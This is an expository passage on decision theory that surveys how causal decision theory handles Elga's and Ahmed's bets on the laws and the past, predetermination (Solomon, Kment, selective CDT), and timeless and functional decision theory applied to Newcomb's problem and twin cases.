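Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's algebra but not the assumption that the agent has the same credences in both problems when she chooses. Fusco treats the laws as a predictor. The agent is sure that some laws predict her act, and D is her leading candidate. She does not know whether D is true. She also does not know what D predicts about her hand, because that depends on facts about the past too detailed for anyone to know. As she makes up her mind, she becomes more confident that she will perform one of the acts, and so more confident that D predicted it. The prizes influence which act she settles on, so she can start both problems with the same credences and finish them with different ones.

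Fusco illustrates this with a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that he would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that he would go. If he is 75 percent confident that he will stay, then under CDT, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. Going becomes better once he is more than 40 percent confident that he will go. He will think that he chose well wherever he ends up.

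In a Newcomb version, a predictor put $20 in his bank account if she forecast that he would stay, and $5 awaits him in Secaucus whatever she forecast. Going is now $5 better, however confident he is of either forecast. So he may stay in the first problem, becoming sure that he was predicted to stay, but go in the Newcomb version, becoming sure that he was predicted to go.

According to Fusco, Elga has shown only that no one can reach both verdicts while calculating with the same credences. An objector might make the agent face both problems at once, but then the prizes add up and the result may not be a Newcomb problem. If keeping her hand down earns $1,000 and a correct answer about D earns $100, keeping it down still dominates. If the correct answer earns $2,000, keeping her hand down no longer dominates, and she may reasonably give up the $1,000 to affirm D. Fusco's version of CDT lets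 her settle on any act that still looks at least as good as the alternatives once she is nearly certain that she will perform it.

This is a plausible account of how prizes can affect an agent's expectations, but it does not seem to avoid the proof's conclusion. CDT's verdicts about the man in Hoboken differ even if his credences stay fixed. If he is 75 percent confident that he will stay, CDT recommends staying in the first problem and going in the Newcomb version, where going is worth $20 and staying $15. Elga's two verdicts, by contrast, conflict at every set of credences. Fusco holds that keeping the hand down is better in Newcomb on the Past however the agent's credences evolve, and grants that the two empty cells stay empty. It then follows from Elga's proof that raising her hand can never score higher than keeping it down in the bet on the laws, whatever her credences become.

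For example, she might become almost certain that she will raise her hand, while her credence in D stays at 0.9. Her credence in H must then be at least about 0.9, because D and a raised hand entail H. Since she has no influence over the past, H keeps that probability when she supposes that her hand stays down. But H can be true with her hand down only if D is false, so denying D would also win with a probability of at least about 0.9. She therefore needs a different way of supposing the act in each problem to reach both verdicts, because changing her credences is not enough.

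### Letting the context decide what stays fixed

McNamara derives different ways of supposing from the fact that conditionals depend on context. If Caesar had fought in Korea, it can sound right to say that he would have used nuclear weapons or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the conversation has been about modern armies or about Caesar. McNamara proposes that context makes certain questions salient, and that we hold their true answers fixed when we evaluate a conditional. In a decision, the answer to a salient question must be independent of the agent's influence, compatible with every act open to her, and sufficient to determine each act's payoff.

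In the bet on the laws, the question is whether D is true. If the answer is held fixed, affirming is worth 0.9 and denying is worth 0.1. In Newcomb's problem, the question is what the opaque box contains, and CDT recommends taking both boxes, as usual.

We can analyze the bet on the past by asking whether H is true, which gives the table in which High dominates. We can also analyze it by first asking whether D is true.

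| | D is true | H is true, D is false | Both are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | wins $1 | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| **High** | loses $1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |

High does not dominate in this table, because Low is better if D is true. The agent cannot hold fixed the answers to both questions, since combining them brings back the two empty cells. McNamara proposes holding fixed only what the two questions have in common, which here is nothing. Every ordering of the worlds the agent considers possible then counts as an acceptable measure of similarity. McNamara uses a result about conditionals to show that in such a context, the agent's credence that an act would lead to an outcome equals her credence in the outcome given the act. CDT and EDT then agree that Low is worth about $1 and High about −$1, so the agent should take Low.

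The theory also handles a variant by Brian Hedden in which the agent bets on whether the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine that she takes Low. Taking High when this proposition is true would be a contradiction. No assignment of true and false is compatible with both acts, so again nothing remains fixed, and she should take Low.

The main drawback is that so much depends on which questions are salient. Elga warned that it would be hard to specify in general which supposition goes with which decision, especially for choices that combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past. The same difficulty arises for Newcomb's problem if the laws guarantee a correct forecast. Let D be the theory that contains those laws. The agent's act does not influence whether D is true, both acts are compatible with D, and if D is true, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. By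 the standard McNamara applies to the bet on the past, whether D is true also seems to be a salient question. The decision theory would then treat the boxes like the bet and recommend taking one. McNamara holds that two-boxing dominates in Newcomb's problem on every admissible reading of the conditionals. That claim seems to hold if the forecaster merely happens to be right, but not if the laws of nature guarantee a correct forecast.

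### Putting credence in the empty cells

Williamson and Sandgren want CDT to hold the laws fixed without having to stop holding the past fixed. They argue that everyone agrees the scientist cannot influence the laws, so whether D is true should serve as the dependency hypothesis. Affirming D is then worth her credence in it, 0.9, and denying it is worth 0.1. The problem is to explain how D could still have been true if she had acted otherwise.

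Williamson and Sandgren offer two explanations. One adds impossible worlds to Lewis's theory of conditionals, following Daniel Nolan. In the nearest world where the scientist gives the other answer, the actual past and D both hold, but she does what they exclude. This puts credence in Elga's empty cells, and his proof does not apply because he assumed that all the worlds are possible. To keep such worlds from making every conditional true, Williamson and Sandgren treat worlds with more impossibilities as more remote. Otherwise, the nearest world where she denies D might be one where she both denies and affirms it, and so is right. A theorist who adopts this repair can no longer answer the charge of incoherence by saying that CDT supposes only a consistent course of events.

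In their other explanation, which needs no impossible worlds, Williamson and Sandgren read the scientist's paper as a claim about the actual world. If she had denied D, a miracle would have happened in the resulting world, but her denial would still have been false, because it would have been about the actual world, where D is true. An objector can insist on a bet about whichever world would result from her answer. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this is not a coherent decision, because how the outcomes depend on her act would itself depend on her act. They also doubt that anyone cares about such a bet.

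Both repairs correct CDT's advice to the scientist, but in doing so they make CDT vulnerable to Ahmed's other bet. If the past and the laws both stay fixed, High again pays $9 more than Low in every column, and CDT recommends a certain loss. Williamson and Sandgren accept that this is a counterexample to the standard theory. They also describe a version of the bet on the laws in which a physicist friend tells the scientist that if D is true, it determines that she will not affirm it. Her credence in D is still 0.9, so CDT still recommends affirming it, even though she now knows that D is false if she affirms it.

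The repair that refers to the actual world allows an even stranger bet. It costs $10 if the agent actually takes it and pays $100 if she actually does not, while turning it down costs nothing. If b is her credence that she will take it, then under CDT taking it is worth 100(1 − b) − 10b, or 100 − 110b, dollars. CDT therefore recommends the bet unless she is at least about 91 percent confident that she will take it, even though anyone who takes it loses $10.

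Williamson and Sandgren conclude that CDT must also disregard some of the combinations it has just admitted. They add a rule from their earlier work that leaves out outcomes the agent knows would violate the actual laws. Kment pursues the same aim in a different way in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*.

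## Theories that leave impossible combinations out

An agent who leaves a combination of act and state out of her calculation has to decide how to redistribute the credence it would have received. One way favors taking both boxes, and another favors taking one. Solomon (2021), in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, argues that causal decision theorists can't ignore such combinations. The standard calculation fails for anyone who thinks her choice might be predetermined, meaning that the past and the laws of nature entail it.

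### An undefined term with a positive weight

Suppose one of the states in a CDT calculation is that the past and the laws entail that the agent takes both boxes. Pairing this state with one-boxing produces a contradiction, so there is no amount of money she would win. The pair therefore has no utility, which is different from having a utility of zero.

The undefined value would not matter if the pair had zero weight, but the reasoning behind two-boxing gives it a positive weight. The agent holds her credences about the box's contents fixed because her act does not influence the contents. Her act does not influence the past or the laws either, so if her credence that they entail two-boxing is 0.3, that state keeps a weight of 0.3 when she evaluates one-boxing. The sum then includes 0.3 times an undefined quantity, so one-boxing has no expected utility. A credence of one in a billion would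 have the same effect.

Pruss (2010) had described a version of the problem a decade earlier in *Causal decision theory and determinism*. Pruss imagines Fred, who knows everything causally upstream of the agent's choice, and interprets CDT as having the agent estimate which act would be better news to Fred. If determinism is true, Fred already knows what the agent will do, and it makes no sense to ask how he would take the news that she did something else. One of the two values she is trying to estimate therefore does not exist. Pruss concludes that an agent who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate, and that even taking determinism seriously as a possibility causes problems.

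Primitive conditional credences, which repaired Lewis's formula for a perfect prediction, are no help with a contradiction.

The problem arises only if something outside the agent's influence entails her act. Only then does the reasoning behind two-boxing give positive weight to a contradictory pair of act and state. The state "The forecast is two-boxing and I will take both boxes" is inconsistent with taking one box, but Solomon points out that the agent would make this state false by taking one. She can therefore give it zero weight when she evaluates one-boxing. So a perfect prediction doesn't create the problem by itself. Treating decisions as the agent's options, as Hedden does, doesn't help, because the past could entail a decision as easily as a bodily movement.

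The agent might use coarser states, such as "full" and "empty", which are consistent with both acts. Solomon assumes that an act's value should not depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. If that is right, the coarser states only hide the undefined term.

### Three ways to fill the gap

Solomon sees three ways to restore the missing values, each with a serious cost.

The agent could deliberate as though her choice were not predetermined, whatever her evidence. No contradictory pairs would remain, and CDT would again recommend both boxes. Solomon associates this approach with Joyce and with decision theories based on interventions. Kment describes a bet that shows how costly the approach could be for an agent with a very high credence in determinism. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it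 is true and pays $1 if it is false. If she ignores every state in which her act is predetermined, she should bet against determinism, because $1 is better than nothing. An agent who is certain of determinism would have no states left to consider.

Some causal decision theorists would reply that she has no decision to make. Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) answers with an example that has two options, X and Y, and three possible states. One state entails that the agent takes Y, which pays $100. The other two entail that the agent takes X, which loses $100 in one and wins $200 in the other. Barbara is nearly certain of the state in which X loses, and Ian is nearly certain of the state in which X wins. Sandgren and Williamson think that Barbara should take Y and Ian should take X. Telling them both that they have nothing to decide ignores their disagreement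 about which state is actual.

Another approach values a contradictory pair by what *would* happen if the agent performed the act. Lewis is usually read this way. If one-boxing is paired with a past that entails two-boxing, the pair gets the value of a world where a small miracle occurs and she takes one box. CDT then recommends taking both boxes however confident she is that her act is predetermined, but it also gives the advice that Ahmed's bets exploit. Some causal decision theorists accept part of that advice. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, thinks CDT gets the bet on the past right and only the bet on the laws is a real challenge.

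The remaining approach is to give contradictory pairs a weight of zero. Some of the other weights must then increase so that the total is still 1, and CDT's recommendation depends on which ones do.

### Two ways to move the weight

Solomon combines the two possible forecasts with three possibilities about the agent: the past and the laws entail one-boxing, they entail two-boxing, or they entail neither. One of his rules divides the credence in a contradictory pair equally among the consistent pairs with the same forecast. A simpler rule increases all the remaining credences in proportion.

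Suppose the agent is certain that her act is predetermined and that the forecast is right. Let p be her credence that she is predetermined to take one box. The columns show the weight each state has when she supposes an act.

| Forecast, and the act entailed | Her credence | One box, same-forecast rule | Both boxes, same-forecast rule | One box, proportional rule | Both boxes, proportional rule |
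|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, one-boxing | p | p | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One-boxing, two-boxing | 0 | 0 | p/2 | 0 | 0 |
| One-boxing, neither | 0 | 0 | p/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxing, one-boxing | 0 | (1 − p)/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxing, two-boxing | 1 − p | 0 | 1 − p | 0 | 1 |
| Two-boxing, neither | 0 | (1 − p)/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected payoff** | | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

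Under the same-forecast rule, as under imaging, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing at every value of p. Solomon notes that the rule always favors two-boxing, however confident the agent is that her choice is predetermined. The rule removes the contradictions but keeps the cases in which the choice doesn't match the forecast. When the agent supposes that she takes one box, the credence 1 − p goes to states in which the forecast was two-boxing and nothing prevents her from taking one box.

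The rule also keeps the forecast fixed but allows what the past and the laws entail about her to vary, though she controls neither. A causal decision theorist could defend this difference by pointing out that one of the two has to vary and that only the forecast affects the money. But if the laws guarantee that the forecast is right, no mismatch state is consistent, so none can receive the credence.

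The proportional rule removes the mismatch cases along with the contradictions, and it recommends one box by $999,000. It can favor one box even if the agent doubts that her act is predetermined. Let d be her credence that it is. Assume the forecast is certainly right, and that she finds the two acts equally likely whether or not her act is predetermined. When she supposes one-boxing, she drops the states that entail two-boxing, which have a credence of d/2. The remaining states in which the opaque box is full have a total credence of 1/2, so the probability that it is full is 0.5/(1 − d/2), or 1/(2 − d). By the same steps, the probability is (1 − d)/(2 − d) if she supposes two-boxing.

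| Credence that her act is predetermined | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.001 | $500,250 | $500,750 |
| 0.01 | $502,513 | $498,487 |
| 0.5 | $666,667 | $334,333 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing becomes better once d passes about 0.002. It is hard to see how anyone who knows a little physics and neuroscience could be more than 99.8 percent confident that nothing in the past settles what she will do.

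Other rules would put the threshold elsewhere. But if a full box is even slightly more probable on the supposition that the agent one-boxes than on the supposition that they two-box, a large enough prize will make one-boxing better. Solomon considers whether the weights could shrink as the prize grows, which would block this result. He thinks causal decision theorists should be reluctant to accept that, because every rational agent would then have to find better outcomes less likely.

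### Indicative conditionals

An agent can arrive at the proportional rule by supposing her acts indicatively rather than subjunctively. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, but it does not follow that if Oswald had not shot him, somebody else would have. We keep what we know about the assassination when we judge the indicative conditional, whereas we can give some of it up when we judge the subjunctive one. Solomon uses the terms loosely in this way. An answer to an indicative question must keep the supposed state, but an answer to a subjunctive one may describe a world where that state does not hold.

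When an act and a state are consistent, the indicative question has its usual answer. For example, if the opaque box is full and the agent takes both boxes, she gets $1,001,000. But if the state entails that she takes only one box, the question of what she gets if she takes both has no answer. The proportional rule skips such pairs of act and state and averages over the rest in proportion to their credences.

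Solomon counts John Cantwell and Dorothy Edgington among the philosophers whose versions of CDT give contradictory pairs no weight. Cantwell argued in 2013 for stating CDT with indicative conditionals. He evaluates these conditionals on a tree of possible futures that branch from a shared past. If the past and the laws already entail one-boxing, the tree has no branch on which the agent takes both boxes.

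A causal theory can use indicative conditionals without reducing to EDT, even though an agent who trusts the predictor accepts that if she takes both boxes, the opaque one is empty. The theory evaluates each act separately in each state and weights the states by credences that ignore what her act would indicate about them. If she is certain that the forecast is right but also certain that nothing determines her act, the state in which the opaque box is full keeps its weight, and she should take both boxes.

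Edgington's work also suggests how causal beliefs affect what we keep fixed. In Kment's version of one of her examples, you decline to buy ticket 17 in a lottery, and 17 wins. It seems that you would have won if you had bought the ticket. But if the company had used a different lottery machine, 17 might well have lost. We keep the result of the draw fixed when we imagine buying the ticket because buying it would not have affected the draw, whereas changing the machine would have.

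### Selective causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson would exclude an outcome when trying to bring it about would be futile. Their example is Simone, who is convinced that the laws are deterministic. She can bet on H, a proposition about the past in which she has a credence of 0.99. If H is true she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false she loses $10. Under orthodox CDT, the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But Simone also knows that H and the laws together entail that she does not bet, so if she bets, H is false and she loses $10.

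Sandgren and Williamson do not deny that Simone would win the car if H were true and she bet. They think this conditional is true but irrelevant to her choice, because she knows that she could win only if the laws were different. Their theory, selective causal decision theory, has three steps:

1. Exclude the pairs of acts and dependency hypotheses that are not worth taking seriously, such as those the agent knows would violate the laws.
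2. For each act, set aside the hypotheses that are excluded for that act and rescale the agent's credences in the rest in proportion.
3. Calculate the act's expected utility with the rescaled credences, as Lewis would.

For Simone, betting is now worth −$10 and refusing is worth nothing, so she should refuse.

Because the theory excludes act-state pairs rather than whole states, it can also handle cases where each state rules out only some acts. Suppose there are three acts and three states, and each state rules out a different act. The first act pays $100 in the state that rules it out and nothing otherwise. The other two pay $10 in every state that permits them. If the agent has a high enough credence in the state where the first act pays $100, orthodox CDT recommends that act, although she cannot collect the money. Selective CDT values the first act at $0 and the others at $10. It would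 be hard to argue that the agent has no decision to make here, since two acts are possible in every state.

Believing in determinism is not enough to exclude any combination. A determinist deciding whether to take an umbrella knows that one of her options would violate the laws of nature, but she doesn't know which, so she calculates as usual. Sandgren and Williamson therefore expect their theory to agree with CDT about Newcomb's problem.

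It does agree if the agent is certain only that the forecast is right. A mismatch would then be a mistake by the predictor, which need not violate any law. But suppose she is also certain that her act is predetermined. Then in every world she considers possible where the opaque box is full, the past and the laws entail that she takes only that box, and in every such world where it is empty, they entail that she takes both. The standard that Sandgren and Williamson apply to Simone therefore excludes both mismatch cases, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, as under the proportional rule.

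In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon (2022) grants that selective CDT avoids Ahmed's counterexamples and allows for choice under determinism. He considers two-boxing CDT's reason for existing, but doubts that selective CDT can also preserve it in every version of Newcomb's problem. The calculation for a predetermined act supports that doubt.

How often these theories recommend two-boxing depends on how sure the agent must be that an outcome would violate the laws before she excludes it. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty, high credence or knowledge. With a credence threshold of 0.98, for example, an agent could exclude the mismatch cases while still thinking there was some chance that the predictor would make a mistake without violating the laws. They suggest that if she is 98 percent confident that winning big by two-boxing would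 violate the laws, it may be indeterminate whether she should take both boxes, which is already a substantial retreat from the view that agents should always two-box.

Requiring certainty limits how far a theory departs from standard causal decision theory, but it makes the recommendation change when the last doubt disappears. Teddy Seidenfeld had objected to theories that treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one. Sandgren and Williamson reply that the last doubt can be the difference between a possible outcome and an impossible one. This reply works better for them than for someone who one-boxes simply because the prediction is certain, since they exclude outcomes based on what the laws of nature allow.

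They also answer an argument by Ahmed that any fallible predictor can be described as a lottery between a predictor who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. If the agent could use "right" and "wrong" as her states, she would exclude outcomes in every Newcomb problem and always take one box. But whether the predictor is right depends on her act, so "right" and "wrong" are not dependency hypotheses, and their theory does not let her use them as states.

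### Kment's assumption that the act is open

Kment begins with a figure much like Pruss's Fred. He imagines a perfectly rational version of the agent who knows all the facts her decision does not causally affect, including the laws. This better-informed agent can work out what would result from any act that is consistent with those facts. Kment calls the value of that result the act's *real value*. An act that is inconsistent with the unaffected facts has no real value. The actual agent, who does not know all these facts, should estimate each act's real value on the assumption that it has one:

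U(A) = Σ_b Cr(b | A is open) × V(A, b)

Here b ranges over complete descriptions of the unaffected facts, and V(A, b) is the value of the outcome that A and b together entail. An act is open if it is compossible with the unaffected facts, meaning that the agent performs it in some possible world where those facts hold.

Kment's theory is the proportional rule with very detailed states, so it gives the values in the table for different credences that the act is predetermined. If the agent is certain that her act is predetermined, assuming that an act is open amounts to assuming that she performs it, so the theory agrees with EDT. If she is certain that it is not predetermined, both acts are open, so the theory agrees with CDT. Otherwise, each act's value is a weighted average of an evidential value and a causal one.

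Certainty that the prediction is right therefore plays no special role in Kment's theory. Suppose the predictor is only 99 percent reliable, but the agent is certain that her act is predetermined. On Kment's theory, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Selective CDT excludes nothing, because the laws of nature allow the predictor to have made a mistake, so it recommends taking both boxes.

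| What the agent believes | Orthodox CDT | Selective CDT, requiring certainty | Kment | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast certainly right, act not predetermined | Both | Both | Both | One |
| Forecast certainly right, act predetermined | Both | One | One | One |
| Forecast 99 percent reliable, act not predetermined | Both | Both | Both | One |
| Forecast 99 percent reliable, act predetermined | Both | Both | One | One |

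Kment argues for the finer states with a bet on a coin that was tossed yesterday and had a 60 percent chance of landing tails. The agent is certain that determinism is true. Let P be the proposition that the past and the laws entail that she keeps her arm down. Raising it wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises her arm, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails. Kment values raising her arm at 0.4 and keeping it down at 0.6, which seems right.

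Selective CDT recommends raising her arm. Kment points out that she could lawfully win or lose with either act, so his reading excludes no outcomes. If her credence in P is one half, raising her arm is worth 0.7 and keeping it down 0.3. Applying the three steps to each pair of an act and a dependency hypothesis changes these values to about 0.57 and 0.43, which still favors raising it. Every state with heads belongs to the same dependency hypothesis, on which raising her arm wins and keeping it down loses. That hypothesis therefore includes states in which P is true and she cannot raise her arm.

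Kment's theory gives strange advice of its own about another bet on the laws. A scientist must affirm or deny a deterministic theory L. She has a credence of 0.6 that L is true and the past entails that she denies it, 0.1 that L is true and the past entails that she affirms it, and 0.3 that L is false and both answers are open. When she supposes that she affirms L, Kment has her drop the first possibility, so her answer is right with probability 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. When she supposes that she denies L, she drops the second, so her answer is right with probability 0.3/0.9, or one third. On Kment's theory, she should therefore deny L, even though her credence in it is 0.7.

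Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because most of the agent's confidence in L rests on a state in which she doesn't affirm it, and he thinks that state is irrelevant to the value of affirming it. The argument is consistent, but it leaves her denying a theory she thinks is probably true, and the same problem made Ahmed's bet on the laws embarrassing for CDT. In Kment's example, her credence in L conditional on affirming it is still 0.7, so EDT recommends affirming it.

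Kment's theory also makes the choice depend heavily on a small physical difference. Suppose the agent is certain that the past gives one of the acts a chance of 0.9999, without knowing which act, and suppose the predictor is 99 percent reliable. If she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she instead becomes certain that the chance is exactly 1, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Whether to leave $1,000 behind could therefore depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because her credences about the box also change abruptly when she assumes that a particular act is open. But that change in credences follows from the assumption a critic would question, so it gives no independent reason to accept the jump.

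Kment has to reject the ordinary dominance argument because it supports two-boxing in all these cases. His restricted version applies only if each state has the same probability whichever act the agent assumes to be open. If her act is predetermined, the state in which the box is full doesn't meet this condition. Elga proved that the two-boxing verdict about the state of the world in 1900 is incompatible with the sensible answer about the laws, and the same restriction lets an agent who is confident of determinism give up that verdict.

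### Whether these theories are still causal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines CDT as making the probabilities of outcomes depend causally, not merely evidentially, on the act. In the version with a predetermined act and a perfect prediction, selective CDT and Kment's theory both assign a probability of 1 to the box being full if the agent supposes that she one-boxes, and 0 if she supposes that she two-boxes. This dependence is not causal, because her act does not influence what is in the box.

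Sandgren and Williamson deny that this exclusion is evidential. They exclude an act-state pair because the agent already believes it would violate the laws, not because performing the act would be evidence against the state. They then compare the remaining outcomes causally. Ahmed holds that any theory worth calling causal must give some weight to what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, even in worlds she is certain are not actual. Sandgren and Williamson think a causal decision theorist can first use facts about the actual world to decide which outcomes matter. Their explanation is coherent, but in this version of the problem their theory gives exactly the same numbers as EDT.

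Kment thinks philosophers have misunderstood how causation matters to choice. Suppose pressing your button would make the world better tomorrow, but if you don't press it, Mary will press hers, with the same result. Pressing your button would cause the improvement, but you would gain nothing by it unless you cared who caused it. Kment concludes that an agent should not simply look for the act with the best effects. His theory is causal in the sense that she should use her causal beliefs to work out which facts her decision does not affect, and then choose the best act given those facts.

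In practice, though, an agent who follows Kment's theory and is certain that all her choices are predetermined will always agree with an EDT agent. Nozick describes a man who may have inherited a fatal gene and is choosing between graduate school and baseball. If he is certain that his choice is predetermined, Kment's theory recommends baseball whenever EDT does. Selective CDT does not, because a man without the gene can lawfully become an academic and a man with it can lawfully play baseball.

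Solomon cares little about which theory deserves the name "CDT". He argues that philosophers introduced CDT to make sense of the judgment that one should take both boxes, and that they should not accept that judgment merely because they were already committed to causation. If judgments about cases come first, the gene case is a worse problem for Kment than the box case. People disagree about whether to take both boxes, but few would advise the man in the gene case to take up baseball because he had become a determinist.

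## Supposing a different disposition or algorithm

An agent can also avoid the mismatch cases by supposing a change in something earlier than her act. If that earlier thing is responsible for both the act and the forecast, the two change together, so she never has to consider a wrong forecast.

### Moving the decision before the prediction

One participant in the LessWrong dispute set out Newcomb's problem as a timeline. At time 0 the subject is in a deterministic state that Omega can read. At time 1 Omega predicts her choice, and at time 4 she deliberates. The participant argued that her choice is already settled by time 4, so instead of pretending to make it then, she should insert a decision at time 0.5 that causes both the prediction and the act, and apply CDT there. Deciding at time 0.5 to take one box is worth $1,000,000, because it leads Omega to fill the opaque box, while deciding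 to take both is worth $1,000.

Causal decision theorists can accept this calculation. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines people who can make resolutions they cannot reconsider, and points out that a causal agent would resolve to take one box if she could do so before the prediction. But this is advice about which disposition to have when the predictor examines her. The agent in front of the boxes is already at time 4, and adding an earlier decision to the timeline does not let her make it.

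Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also intervenes earlier than the act, but does so to compare decision theories. He adds a variable to the causal model for the theory an agent follows, and scores each theory by supposing that somebody enforces it across a whole population, perhaps through education. If predictors respond to what people have learned, teaching everyone to take one box would lead predictors to fill many boxes. That is a good reason for a school to teach one-boxing, but a pupil whose box is already full or empty faces a different decision.

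Deciding early does help answer a question Nozick put to one-boxers, which was how Newcomb's problem differs from cases where a gene causes both an act and a bad outcome. In Yudkowsky's version of the gene case, 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10 percent of those who don't, because a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. Gum itself protects people. Among those with the gene, 89 percent of chewers die, compared with 99 percent of non-chewers. Among those without it, the figures are 8 percent and 11 percent. A causal agent would bind herself in advance to take one box, but not to avoid gum, because no resolution could remove the gene.

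So the cases differ in what she could have achieved before the forecast. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) try to extend this difference to her choice after the forecast. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. This doesn't follow. A general may be wise to burn his bridges so that the enemy expects him to fight on. But if the bridges are still standing and the battle is lost, what the enemy might have expected is no reason to stay. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that, by CDT's own standards, its followers should stop using it before future predictions, a consequence Joyce accepts.

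### Three places to intervene

In the LessWrong post *Decision theory*, Salamon (2009) asks which variable a deliberating agent should set when she uses Pearl's interventions. She could set her act, as in CDT. She could set her "innards", the physical make-up that turns her perceptions into actions. Or she could set the output of the abstract computation that her brain carries out. A computation here is a fully specified calculation, such as 678 × 987, that many different devices can perform.

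Suppose the prediction is perfect, and let p be her credence that the opaque box is full.

| What she sets | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | The forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | Stays the same |
| Her make-up before the scan | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Changes with the act |
| The output of her computation | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Changes with the act |

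An intervention that gives the agent a one-boxing disposition makes her take one box and also makes the predictor, who scans her, forecast one-boxing. An intervention on the computation her algorithm performs also affects both her act and the forecast, since an accurate predictor works out the same result. With a fallible predictor, both interventions give the same values as evidential decision theory (EDT).

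If the predictor scanned her yesterday, a different make-up today would not change the forecast, and CDT would still recommend taking both boxes. She has to suppose that her make-up was different before the scan, which is the timeline proposal again. A computation avoids this difficulty because its answer, like the answer to 678 × 987, does not depend on the date.

The two proposals also disagree about an opponent who cannot scan the agent but happens to reason exactly as she does. Her disposition has no effect on what he does, so if she supposes only that her disposition is different, she treats his choice as unchanged. An agent who supposes that the computation has a different output also supposes that his choice changes with hers.

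A commenter on Salamon's post described a predictor for which none of these suppositions helps. Omega predicts people's choices only by looking at their foreheads. Everyone with a red dot has had a brain defect that makes them say "one box" to everything, and everyone with a blue dot has had a working brain and taken both boxes. Someone who reasons her way to an answer can suppose that her computation returns "one box", but her dot stays blue and the opaque box stays empty. She has then supposed a mismatch between the prediction and her choice, even if she is certain that the dots are always accurate. Setting the computation therefore removes the mismatch cases only when the predictor works through her reasoning, which even a perfectly accurate predictor might not do.

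### Calculators and twins

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is a detailed version of the proposal to set the computation. He argues for adding a variable for the computation with an example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. You inspect both, transistor by transistor, and confirm that each is about to multiply 678 by 987. You haven't done the multiplication, but you know the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each answer a credence of one half.

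You are also certain that the two screens will agree. An ordinary causal graph can't represent this. Once you know the complete state of both machines, you learn nothing more from their shared history, so the screens are independent in the graph and each of the four pairs of answers has a probability of one quarter. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the product itself, with an arrow to each screen. The variable represents your ignorance of arithmetic rather than a physical cause, but this ignorance affects your reasoning much as ignorance of a common cause does.

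He then imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At seven o'clock the predictor copies Andy, runs the copy to see what it chooses, and fills the box accordingly. Andy chooses at eight. His choice and the copy's are results of the same computation, so when Andy supposes that the computation returns "one box", he also supposes that the copy took one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) develops the same idea. They write the three theories as instructions to choose the act a with the highest value of

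EDT: E(V | Act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value on the supposition after the bar. P is the agent's credences, and G is a graph of how things depend on one another, including on the results of computations. FDT(P, G) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when it starts from P and G.

Their first example is a game between perfect psychological twins. Two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. One twin's payoffs are these:

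| | Her twin cooperates | Her twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs in the twin prisoner's dilemma are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent. CDT therefore values defecting at $1,000 more than cooperating, so twins who follow it both defect and get $1,000 each. An agent who follows FDT instead considers what would happen if the reasoning both twins share led to each choice, and so values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000.

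EDT also recommends cooperating, but FDT, unlike EDT, recommends chewing the gum. The gene does not compute anyone's decision, so FDT holds it fixed when the agent supposes a different choice. FDT also recommends leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. If the agent's algorithm instead produced the decision to take both boxes on seeing a full box, the predictor would have left that box empty.

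### Which theory supposes something impossible

Like the LessWrong critics, Yudkowsky and Soares object that a causal agent imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake. They give this diagnosis of CDT under the heading "Impossible Interventions", and compare the dominance argument to supposing that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

Yudkowsky's stronger charge in Andy's case is that supposing Andy takes one box after his copy took both means supposing that one computation has two answers. He calls this a "definitely impossible possible world".

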